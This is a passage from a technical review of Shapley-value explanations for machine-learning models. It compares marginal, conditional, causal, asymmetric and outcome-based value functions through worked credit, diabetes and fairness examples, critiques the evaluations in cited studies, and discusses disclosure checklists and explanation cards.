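A present feature can influence its effects but not its causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts salaries from age, education and seniority. When only education is present, the marginal value draws seniority without regard to education, although education affects it. The conditional value adjusts both seniority and age to match education, even though education cannot change a person's age. The causal value adjusts seniority but leaves age at its usual distribution.

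### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. This resembles the split of conditional attributions into a model part and a dependence part, but it sets the present features instead of observing them. When feature i joins a coalition S and the features T are still absent,

direct effect = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_T) | do(x_S)] − E[f(X) | do(x_S)]

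indirect effect = E[f(X) | do(x_S, xᵢ)] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_T) | do(x_S)].

The direct effect comes before the absent features respond, and the indirect effect comes from their response.

In the credit example, if long service raises income, years in job has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.5, and income's effect is entirely direct. These results match the model and dependence parts. If age explains the correlation between years in job and income instead, the indirect effect is 0, but the dependence part is still 0.5.

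### Four graphs that fit the same data

Heskes and colleagues compare four causal graphs for two features. All four graphs produce the same data distribution, and the model, which uses only the second feature, stays the same. For the credit example, the graphs give these attributions, with years in job first and income second.

| Causal graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: years in job raises income | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
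| Fork: income raises years in job | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 |
| Common cause: age raises both | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 |
| Cycle: each raises the other | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |

The marginal and conditional values don't depend on the graph. The causal value equals one of them here, but no amount of data on these two features would show which.

To handle the cycle, Heskes and colleagues also assume that the data come from the equilibrium of a process in which setting one feature shifts the other exactly as much as observing it would. In other kinds of feedback, the two shifts differ. For example, if each feature equals half of the other plus independent noise of equal variance, observing the first feature at 1 implies an average of 0.8 for the second, but setting it to 1 implies an average of only 0.5.

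Heskes and colleagues use a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., to argue that these differences matter to people. They picked two days in 2012, one in October and one in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal attributions explained the two predictions almost identically, mostly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal attributions credited both season and temperature, and they differed between the two days.

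Heskes and colleagues find this explanation more natural and, like Merrick and Taly, appeal to people's habit of comparing an event with what is normal. This is a plausible account of how people talk about bicycle rentals, but they didn't test the explanations on users and say that such studies are still needed.

### Counting only orders that put causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, another way to use causal knowledge. This method keeps the conditional value but averages only over orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. In the chain, years in job must come before income. Years in job adds 1 to the expected score and income then adds another 1, so each feature's attribution is 1. The root cause receives all the credit for its indirect effect, whereas the ordinary causal attributions split that credit evenly between the two features.

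van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use the method to study relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Adding genetic data to a model that already includes disease stage often improves its predictions only slightly, which can make genes look unimportant. But genes may affect survival through disease stage. With genes, stage and one other feature such as age, three orders put genes before stage:

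- genes, stage, age
- genes, age, stage
- age, genes, stage

Stage therefore receives credit only for what it adds once the genes are known. In a simulation, imposing such an order raised one feature's importance from half that of another feature to twice that.

Restricting the orders doesn't replace a full causal graph. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* shows that asymmetric conditional attributions are the same whether two features share a common cause or cause each other. If age explains the correlation in the credit example, neither feature has to come first, and years in job still receives 0.5. Combining the restricted orders with the causal value corrects this, giving 0 to years in job and 2 to the other feature.

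Heskes and colleagues also object that a causal link of zero strength can change asymmetric attributions. Their example is the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. The features are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. Knowing one feature leaves the average output at 0.5, and knowing both determines the output. For an input with output 1, the feature that comes second adds 0.5, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25. If an analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second, without changing the data or the model, only one order remains and the attributions become 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

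The jump comes from the interaction. In a model that adds independent features, each contributes the same amount in every order, so an extra arrow makes no difference. With XOR, the credit for the interaction goes to whichever feature comes last, so the supposed cause loses credit. Ordinary causal attributions avoid the jump because they use every order, and a very weak arrow changes them only slightly. They are still sensitive to a wrong arrow when the correlation is strong, as the difference between 0.5 and 0 for years in job shows.

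### Giving credit to arrows instead of features

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, try to keep the causal order while giving causes a share of interactions. Their method, DAG-SHAP, sets the value that one arrow transmits and leaves the feature's other arrows unchanged. For example, the applicant's actual years in job could influence her income while the model receives a random value for years in job. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the credits for its outgoing arrows.

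In the credit example with the chain, this gives 1 and 1, like the asymmetric method. In the XOR example, it reduces the jump but doesn't remove it. With an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, three orders of the arrows are possible. The second feature completes the pair in two of them and the first feature in one, so the second gets 1/3 and the first gets 1/6, instead of 0.25 each.

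Sun and colleagues support DAG-SHAP with a model that returns the larger of two features. The first is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second is the first plus another uniform amount. For the input (1, 2), they report that the causal value gives 0.75 and 1.25, while DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.5. They argue that the first feature should get more because it also raises the second. But they set the output to 0 when no features are present and use averages elsewhere. With the average output of 1 as the starting point, the causal value gives 0.25 and 0.75, and DAG-SHAP gives 0.5 to each. Equal shares make sense here because the output is the sum of the two uniform amounts, and both are 0.5 above average.

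They also tested the methods on one synthetic and two real data sets. The table shows the average absolute difference from their benchmark attributions for neural networks, so lower is better.

| Method | Synthetic data | Census income | US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
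| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP has a large advantage because of how Sun and colleagues built the benchmark. They made a separate copy of a feature for each of its outgoing arrows, applied the asymmetric causal method to the copies and added up the results. Since this is almost the definition of DAG-SHAP, the test shows that the program calculates DAG-SHAP values correctly, but it doesn't show that people should prefer to assign credit by arrow.

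The method is practical for fairly large graphs. Explaining one prediction on a graph with 100 features and 200 arrows took 57.5 seconds, using 128 sampled orders and a server running 128 threads.

### Explaining the real outcome

All the methods so far explain the model's output, f. Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022 to explain the real outcome, Y, with the value function

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

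For a lender, Y could be whether the applicant repays. The attributions then describe how her circumstances affect repayment, and their definition doesn't involve the lender's model. Some papers treat the two quantities as the same. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) describes "causal Shapley value" as another name for do-Shapley. Sun and colleagues distinguish the two by whether they explain f or Y.

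The difference matters whenever a model uses a feature that predicts the outcome without affecting it. Suppose a lender's model uses the brand of an applicant's phone because richer people tend to buy certain brands. The phone's do-Shapley value is zero because changing it wouldn't help her repay, but its causal value can be nonzero because changing it would change the model's score. The two methods agree if the model predicts the average outcome correctly, there are no hidden common causes, and the outcome doesn't affect any feature.

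Estimating do-Shapley values used to require a separate formula for each coalition. In the salary example, the back-door formula for setting education requires a model that predicts salary from education and age. Other coalitions need different formulas and models, and d features can require up to 2ᵈ formulas.

Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole process that generated the data. The model follows the causal graph and contains a function for each variable, with random noise to represent unmeasured influences. To find v(S), they set the features in S, simulate the variables those features affect and average the outcome. The learned functions needn't match the real ones. If the graph is correct and the model reproduces the data distribution, the result is correct for every effect that can be determined from the graph and the data.

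Setting one feature can make setting another redundant. If years in job affects repayment only through income, then setting both has the same effect as setting income alone. Witter and colleagues group coalitions that must have the same value and calculate each value once. With d features, the number of groups ranges from about d to 2ᵈ, depending on the graph. When the number of calculations approaches the number of groups, their estimates can be several orders of magnitude more accurate than those from earlier methods. The benchmark is the exact do-Shapley values of a learned causal model, so these comparisons measure the accuracy of the calculation, not whether the causal model is right.

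The shortcut helps much less when the aim is to explain f. Each input feeds directly into the model, so no other feature can block its effect on the output. If the model uses all d features, every coalition may have a different value.

Hidden common causes sometimes make an effect impossible to determine from the graph and the data. Witter and colleagues also prove that if the effect of setting each feature on its own can be determined, so can the effect of setting any combination of features. With 20 features, an analyst therefore needs 20 checks instead of about a million.

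### When the outcome causes the features

A causal graph doesn't prevent every misleading attribution. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a test for diabetes in patients who have eaten breakfast. The measured blood glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether a patient has diabetes. It is still useful to a model that predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrates, because a large breakfast offers another explanation for high glucose.

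For a patient with a carbohydrate intake of 110 and a glucose level of 135, the best possible model predicts almost no chance of diabetes. Setting only carbohydrates to her value leaves the average prediction at 0.15, because the breakfast also raises glucose by the amount the model adjusts for. Setting only glucose to her value raises the average prediction to about 0.56, and then adding her carbohydrates lowers it to almost zero. Carbohydrates therefore receive a causal attribution of about −0.28, and glucose receives +0.13.

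A patient could easily take the negative attribution for carbohydrates to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe call this attribution false, which seems right if the explanation is supposed to be about the disease. But the attribution accurately describes the model, which lowers its prediction when carbohydrates rise and glucose stays fixed.

Do-Shapley values don't give a useful explanation either. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in this example, so both receive zero, even though glucose makes the test informative.

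Martin and Haufe propose to observe the feature of interest and set the others. When feature i joins S, its contribution becomes

E[Y | xᵢ, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)].

Setting glucose by intervention, unlike observing it, gives no information about what caused it, including diabetes. The carbohydrates eaten at breakfast can therefore no longer explain away a high reading, and they receive an attribution of zero. More generally, any feature with no unblocked path to the outcome in the causal graph receives zero.

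These cc-Shapley values don't satisfy efficiency, so they needn't add up to the difference between a patient's risk and the average. For the same patient, carbohydrates receive 0 and glucose about +0.035, even though her risk is 0.15 below average. This makes the values hard to read as an explanation of one person's prediction. They suit a researcher who wants to know which features are associated with the disease, and Martin and Haufe define them using the outcome Y instead of a particular model.

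The asymmetric method handles this patient better, giving 0 to carbohydrates and −0.15 to glucose. But Martin and Haufe show that if diabetes affects one measurement, which then affects a second, the method always adds the first before the second. The second then receives no credit, even if it would be a good predictor on its own.

Martin and Haufe tested their approach on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each, examining how one feature's importance changed when they took a second into account. If the second feature was mainly a common effect, like glucose in the breakfast example, observing it often changed the first feature's importance considerably, while setting it left the importance almost unchanged. In a simulated example, ordinary Shapley values wrongly linked a high body-mass index to a lower risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley values restored the positive association.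 Both results follow from the definition of cc-Shapley values. On real protein data, cc-Shapley values were closer than ordinary Shapley values to each protein's individual association with the target, but there were no known correct attributions to compare them with.

### Where the graph comes from

An analyst rarely knows the complete causal graph. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask only for groups of features in causal order and for why the features within each group are correlated. For the bicycle data, they put the long-term trend first, the season second and the weather third. If a common cause explains the correlations within a group, setting one feature does not change the others. If the features influence one another, the others respond as they would if the value had been observed rather than set.

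When all the features are in a single group, the first assumption gives the marginal value and the second gives the conditional value. The calculation needs the same estimates of how features vary together as conditional attributions do, and it can require considerably more computation than the marginal method.

The order of the groups doesn't show how much of a correlation is causal. Suppose that years in job raises income by 0.25 per unit and that age accounts for the rest of their 0.5 correlation. The correct causal attributions are 0.25 and 1.75. An analyst who puts years in job before income and leaves out age would treat the whole correlation as causal and get 0.5 and 1.5, however much data they had.

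One response is to calculate the attributions under several plausible graphs. Bucur cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues that considered three graphs when relating socioeconomic conditions to the spread of COVID-19. A result would be more credible if it held under every graph, although all of them could omit the same hidden cause.

Another response is to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once other variables are known, then adds arrowheads where the pattern of independences allows only one direction. The method assumes that there are no hidden variables, and even then it leaves some links without a direction. For jointly normal features such as years in job and income, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well,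 so the algorithm can't determine whether the attributions should be (0.5, 1.5) or (0, 2). Other algorithms can find the direction in special cases, such as linear systems with noise that isn't normal.

Ng and colleagues start with the causal value, multiply each feature's attribution by its estimated share of the total causal effects on the outcome, and then rescale the results to restore their original sum. This counts causal strength twice. If years in job affects repayment only through income, the weights in the credit example are 1/3 and 2/3, and the attributions change from 0.5 and 1.5 to 0.29 and 1.71. The rescaling can also produce very large values if the weighted attributions nearly cancel.

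Tests of Causal SHAP show both the appeal and the danger of this approach. In the simulated data, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. For one explained case, Kernel SHAP gave coffee an attribution of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35, close to the reference value of 5.22, but that reference came from running SHAP without coffee among the features. Causal SHAP gives a weight of zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, however the model uses it, so the method could hide a model's mistaken reliance on coffee.

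On two medical data sets, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model separated people with a condition from those without it. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome, compared with 0.8589 for conditional attributions. For colorectal cancer it scored 0.6271, compared with 0.6263 for Kernel SHAP. These differences are far smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were around 0.02. The learned graphs therefore had no clear benefit on this measure, which tests how useful features are for prediction and not whether their causal effects are correct.

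### Auditing a model without a graph of the world

A correct causal graph of the features may still leave out how a decision was made. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. They argue that her gender caused the rejection. Suppose that half of applicants are men, half have good credit and the two are unrelated. The average approval rate is 0.25, and it falls to zero once either Alice's gender or her credit is known. Gender and credit each receive an attribution of −0.125 under both the causal and the marginal value.

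A bank that checked credit first and gender second would approve and reject exactly the same people as one that checked gender first, so no value function that uses only the model's outputs could tell the two banks apart. Urbaniak and colleagues can, because their method uses a causal model of the decision's steps and holds some of those steps fixed at what actually happened. This requires even more causal knowledge than the method of Heskes and colleagues.

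An auditor who only wants to know whether the lender's program uses years in job doesn't need a causal graph, because the marginal attribution of years in job is zero under every graph. Its causal attribution could be 0.5 or 0 for the same program, depending on a claim about the labour market that the lender and the auditor may dispute. A lender could also make a sensitive feature look less important by choosing a different graph, without changing the model.

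Splitting attributions into direct and indirect effects gives partial protection against errors in the causal graph. If the model doesn't use a feature, that feature's direct effect is zero under every graph. For features the model does use, the size of the direct effect can still depend on the graph. In the credit example, income's direct effect is 1.5 if long service raises pay and 2 if age explains the correlation between the two.

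## Matching the definition of absence to the question asked

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional values should depend on what people want to learn. They call the marginal value "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses. They call the conditional value "true to the data" because it accounts for correlations between features and spreads credit among those that carry similar information. They support their argument with three studies, all of which use linear models and assume that the features are jointly normal when computing conditional attributions.

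### Mortality, loans and genes

The first study used health survey records from 25,535 people in the United States. A linear model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict whether each person would die within five years. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI's marginal attribution was zero for everyone. When Chen and colleagues added BMI to the features to explain, the conditional attributions assigned some credit to BMI and less to the other four features. They suggest checking for proxies of a sensitive feature in the same way, but note that correlation analysis could also find them. The study illustrates how the definitions differ but doesn't test which is more useful.

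Chen and colleagues attempted such a test in the loan study. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal rankings than with the conditional ones.

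No other ranking could have done better than the marginal rankings in this test. Chen and colleagues measured risk in log odds, which in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features. Setting feature i to its mean therefore lowers the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's marginal attribution. Changing features in order of their marginal attributions, from largest to smallest, gives the largest possible fall at every step. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation, but still present the result as evidence that marginal attributions help applicants more.

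The test also changes one field and leaves the others alone, which applicants often can't do in real life. *Shapley Explanations* distinguishes between asking what would happen if an applicant resubmitted the form with a higher income and asking what would happen if she actually earned more. If she always saves a fixed share of her income, earning more would also raise her savings, which the lender's model may use, so the marginal value suits only the question about the form.

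The conditional value did better in the gene study. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug. The response was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average absolute attribution. Conditional rankings included more of the 40 genes than marginal ones up to each position in the list, and both did better than chance.

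When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest. If it drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated neighbour, the dropped gene's marginal attribution is zero, but its conditional attribution can still be nonzero. Chen and colleagues then tried an elastic net, a linear model that tends to spread weight across correlated features. Its marginal attributions found more of the 40 genes than the lasso's did. Chen and colleagues describe the elastic net with marginal attributions and the lasso with conditional attributions as similarly effective. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop.

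Much of the conditional value's advantage therefore came from compensating for the lasso's choice of genes. If the model had recovered the true formula, the marginal value would have given credit to exactly the 40 correct genes, while the conditional value would also have given some to any of the other 960 that were correlated with them. The study supports spreading credit when a model has chosen arbitrarily among similar features, but it doesn't show that conditional attributions are generally better at finding causes.

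The phrase "true to the data" is ambiguous. A biologist may want to find genes that predict a drug response, or genes that would change the response if a treatment altered them. *Shapley Explanations* recommends the conditional value for the first aim and the causal value for the second. Chen and colleagues' two categories are a useful start, but a reader who accepts them still has to choose between these aims.

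Chen and colleagues suggest that future models could avoid the conflict by using independent underlying factors as inputs, since the marginal and conditional values agree when features are independent. The explanation would then be about those factors, which an applicant might find harder to understand than her income or years in a job.

### What a zero attribution means

Many users look for zero scores to check that a model ignores a protected feature or to decide which measurements they can drop. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) examine when a zero score justifies such conclusions. They point out that calling a feature "irrelevant" can mean that the model never uses it, that it carries no information about the outcome, that predictions are just as accurate without it, or that changing it has no effect in the world.

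A feature receives a Shapley value of zero if it changes v in no coalition, but it can also receive zero when it does change v, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel.

This can be misleading, as in the credit model, whose score is 2 × income. An applicant with a years-in-job value of 1 and an income of 0.25 has a score of 0.5. With the conditional value, learning her income first raises the expected score from 0 to 0.5. If her years in job are already known, the expected score is 1, and learning her income lowers it to 0.5. The two contributions average to zero, so income receives zero although it is the only feature the model uses, and years in job receives the entire 0.5.

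| Value function | What guarantees a zero | What else can produce one |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reference | The model never uses the feature, or the explained input and the reference agree on it | Contributions that cancel across coalitions |
| Marginal | The model never uses the feature | Contributions that cancel across coalitions or background cases |
| Conditional | Learning the feature's value changes the expected output in no coalition | Contributions that cancel across coalitions |
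| Causal | Setting the feature changes the average output in no coalition, under the assumed graph | Contributions that cancel across coalitions |

The marginal attribution for income is zero for any applicant with an average income, because her comparisons with richer and poorer applicants cancel. Zeros for every applicant are much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. In a linear model, they mean that the feature's coefficient is zero, provided that the feature varies. A non-zero marginal attribution for even one applicant shows that the model uses the feature, unless it comes from estimation error.

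Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature's causal value is zero if setting it changes nothing in any coalition. The formula printed with their result requires only that setting the feature on its own changes nothing, which does not guarantee a value of zero. In the XOR example, setting one of the two features leaves the average output at 0.5, but each feature still receives 0.25 because setting both changes it. Raskutti and colleagues stress that they have shown only that cancellation is possible, and they know of no study that establishes how often it happens in practice.

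One alternative, MinShap, measures how much a feature improves a model's predictions when added to different coalitions of other features, and takes the smallest improvement instead of the average. A zero then means that the feature adds nothing once all the others are present, but only if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. XOR violates this condition. An engineer who can run the model can check more directly by varying the feature in many cases, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the output ever changes.

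### Testing for fairness

A zero attribution can mislead an auditor even when nothing cancels. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a feature x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the protected feature is its square, so people belong to group 1 or group 4. In a simple version, the model's score is x₁. The protected feature's marginal attribution is zero because the model doesn't use it, and its conditional attribution is zero because both groups have an average score of 0.

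However, the scores in group 4 are more spread out. If a lender approves everyone who scores above 1.5, it approves half of group 4 and nobody in group 1. An auditor could detect this difference by explaining the approval decision instead of the score. The protected feature would then have a conditional attribution of 0.125 in group 4 and −0.125 in group 1, but its marginal attribution would still be zero.

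Mougan and colleagues conclude that auditors shouldn't rely on the protected feature's own attribution. They propose training a second classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict people's group from the attributions of the other features. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the model treats the groups differently. Ferrara, who helped design the inspector, explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that this can reveal more than comparing outcomes, because a model might favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the overall results look equal.

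Mougan and colleagues tested whether the choice between marginal and conditional attributions affects the inspector's performance. They used US census data to predict income, employment, whether people had moved house and how long they travelled to work, and compared one pair of groups, "White" and "Other". The inspector scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on the four tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Switching between the two types of attribution changed each score by no more than 0.000001.

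This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because both the original models and the inspectors were linear. With a linear model and normally distributed features, marginal and conditional attributions are both weighted sums of the feature values. A linear inspector can usually adjust its weights to offset the difference, so it can predict the groups equally well from either set. The inspector's coefficients for the income task were also almost identical for the two sets, except for one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. This suggests that the attributions themselves barely differed, which is surprising because census features such as age and marital status are usually correlated.

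The choice between marginal and conditional attributions can matter a great deal when the model ignores a feature. Suppose a credit model uses only income, and two groups of applicants have the same distribution of incomes but differ in years in job. The model gives both groups the same distribution of scores. The marginal attributions depend only on income, so an inspector can't use them to tell the groups apart. The conditional attributions also depend on years in job, so an inspector could use them to identify the groups and report unequal treatment.

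Whether that would be a false alarm depends on what fairness requires. Raskutti and colleagues match common fairness criteria to different kinds of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group membership. Equalized odds requires the same independence among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same if the protected attribute were changed. A marginal attribution of zero for sex does not guarantee any of these, since the model may still use proxies for sex.

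### Do people decide better with some versions?

In a user study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function affects decisions in high-stakes settings. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether individual cases were risky. The cases came from five data sets covering maternal health, credit applications, home equity loans, income and real card payments. Participants saw the model's risk score for each case. Most cases also had an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons based on them. The researchers randomly varied the version of Shapley values used in the explanations but kept the display the same.

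None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower with marginal attributions to 19% higher when each absent feature was drawn separately. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the estimate for marginal attributions implies a 95% interval from about 47% lower to 9% higher, so a substantial effect remains possible.

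Confidence changed much more clearly. Conditional attributions raised the odds of greater confidence by 58%, the largest increase of the eight. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage people to trust a model more without helping them judge when it is wrong.

They also checked whether standard benchmark scores predicted participants' ratings of the same explanations. None of the scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features, which are supposed to be easier to use, were associated with lower confidence. One version draws background cases only from those with a particular model output. It concentrated credit the most and did best on a test that restores features in order of importance, but the odds of participants rating it as clear were 32% below average.

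The study understates a complication in its method. It trained neural networks to approximate each version's attributions quickly. For conditional attributions, the network's top feature matched the one from a slower, more accurate calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal attributions. The match was worst, at 53%, for a version that fills gaps from cases constructed to change the prediction. These two least accurate approximations produced the largest increases in confidence, which is worrying for anyone who treats confidence as a sign of a good explanation. The differences in accuracy also make the study a less clean comparison of the definitions.

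The task also limits how well the study tests Chen and colleagues' claim. Participants decided whether a case was risky. They were not asked which features the model used, which features were informative or what an applicant could change, which are the questions on which the value functions are meant to differ. The study also left out causal attributions because of the computation and assumptions they require. Its results give good reason to doubt that benchmark scores measure usefulness, but a test of matching explanations to questions would need tasks based on those questions.

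### One applicant, several answers

The table lists the attributions for the applicant at (years 1, income 1), whose score is 2. The restricted marginal value uses the region containing the densest 95% of applicants.

| Value function | Years in job | Income | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference: average applicant | 0 | 2 | Why is her score 2 and not the average applicant's 0? |
| Single reference: better-paid applicant | 0 | −2 | Why is her score 2 and not this applicant's 4? |
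| Single reference: on the cut-off | 0 | −1 | Why did she fall short of the required 3? |
| Marginal: all applicants | 0 | 2 | How do the entries in her record move the score away from the average? |
| Marginal: restricted to realistic records | 0.13 | 1.87 | How do they do so if only realistic records count? |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1.5 | How much does learning each fact change the score one would expect? |
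| Causal: long service raises income | 0.5 | 1.5 | How would setting her real circumstances change the average score? |
| Causal: age raises both | 0 | 2 | The same question, with a different account of the correlation |
| Asymmetric: service comes before income | 1 | 1 | How much does each feature add once its causes are known? |

Some rows contain the same numbers but support different conclusions, and a reader who sees only a bar chart can't tell which conclusion applies. The pair (0.5, 1.5) could mean that years in job helps to predict the score, or that staying longer in a job raises it. Only the causal reading would justify advising her to stay in her job, and it depends on the assumed graph. Similarly, (0, 2) could describe which fields the program uses, or depend on a claim about why service and income are correlated.

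### Checklists and explanation cards

Two recent proposals would require the people who produce explanations to state these choices. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for researchers. The items are:

1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the display transforms the attributions
3. the reference input or background data
4. the value function
5. the method of sampling coalitions, or the path for methods such as integrated gradients
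6. the mathematical properties that hold
7. the approximation error and sources of randomness
8. a check that the attributions change when the model's parameters or training data are randomised
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. known weaknesses that apply

They describe the list as a proposal that the research community has not yet endorsed.

Their worked example is a tree model that predicts default from 14 features. They specify the marginal value, a background of 1,000 training cases and an exact calculation, and they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Another researcher could repeat most of the analysis from this description. But they don't say who needs the explanation or why all training cases are the right comparison.

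In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika proposes a Shapley Value Explainability Card for the people who receive explanations. It records much of the same information, including the output, the comparison group, the grouping of features and the assumptions used to fill gaps. It also has a field for the intended context, where the author must say why the explanation exists.

An artificial example shows why this field is useful. A model uses muscle mass, height and gender to sort candidates for a television survival show into "no", "maybe" and "yes". Men with medium muscle mass get "maybe", while women with the same muscle mass get it only if they are tall enough. A woman with medium muscle mass gets "no", and her agent wants to know why she didn't get "maybe". When Pliatsika explained the model's ordinary output against the whole data set, muscle mass received the most credit. When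 she instead explained whether the output was "maybe", using only "maybe" candidates as background, muscle mass received no credit and gender became the main reason.

The second explanation fits the known rules and answers the agent's question. It could also change whether someone regards the decision as discriminatory. Both explanations used the marginal value, so the example shows that naming the value function isn't enough. Pliatsika changed both the output and the background, so the example doesn't show how much each change contributed.

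Pliatsika acknowledges that one standard version of SHAP would make explanations simpler and easier to compare, but replies that it would also standardize the question, which might not be the one the user asked. She adds that even with complete causal knowledge, someone would still have to choose the comparison group and the output to explain. These replies are convincing against a single compulsory version, but weaker against a default that authors may depart from if they give a reason. Sarpong and Commey recommend something similar for correlated tabular data, with the marginal value as the default and a discussion of the conditional value where the correlations are meaningful.

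Sarpong and Commey are right that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless its value function is stated. Disclosing the value function would let readers tell which row of the table they were looking at, and would let other researchers notice when two apparently conflicting studies had calculated different things.

Matching the definition of absence to the question only works if the labels are clear, and names such as "interventional" and "conditional Tree SHAP" are ambiguous. Reporting the formula and the exact software settings would be safer than relying on a name.

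A complete card can also record a poor choice. A lender could disclose that it compared an applicant only with people of her own age, but she might not realise that this guarantees an age attribution of zero. A lender that used a causal graph could disclose every arrow without having evidence for any of them. Auditors could reduce the room for selective reporting by fixing the settings before anyone sees the attributions, or by asking for results under several settings.

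Neither proposal includes a test of whether readers understand the disclosures or make better decisions with them. Pliatsika calls the card a starting point and asks for versions for people with different levels of technical knowledge. She also leaves guidelines on which settings suit which question to future work. Until those exist, an author can fill in every field of the card correctly and still have no agreed way to show that the explanation answers the applicant's question.
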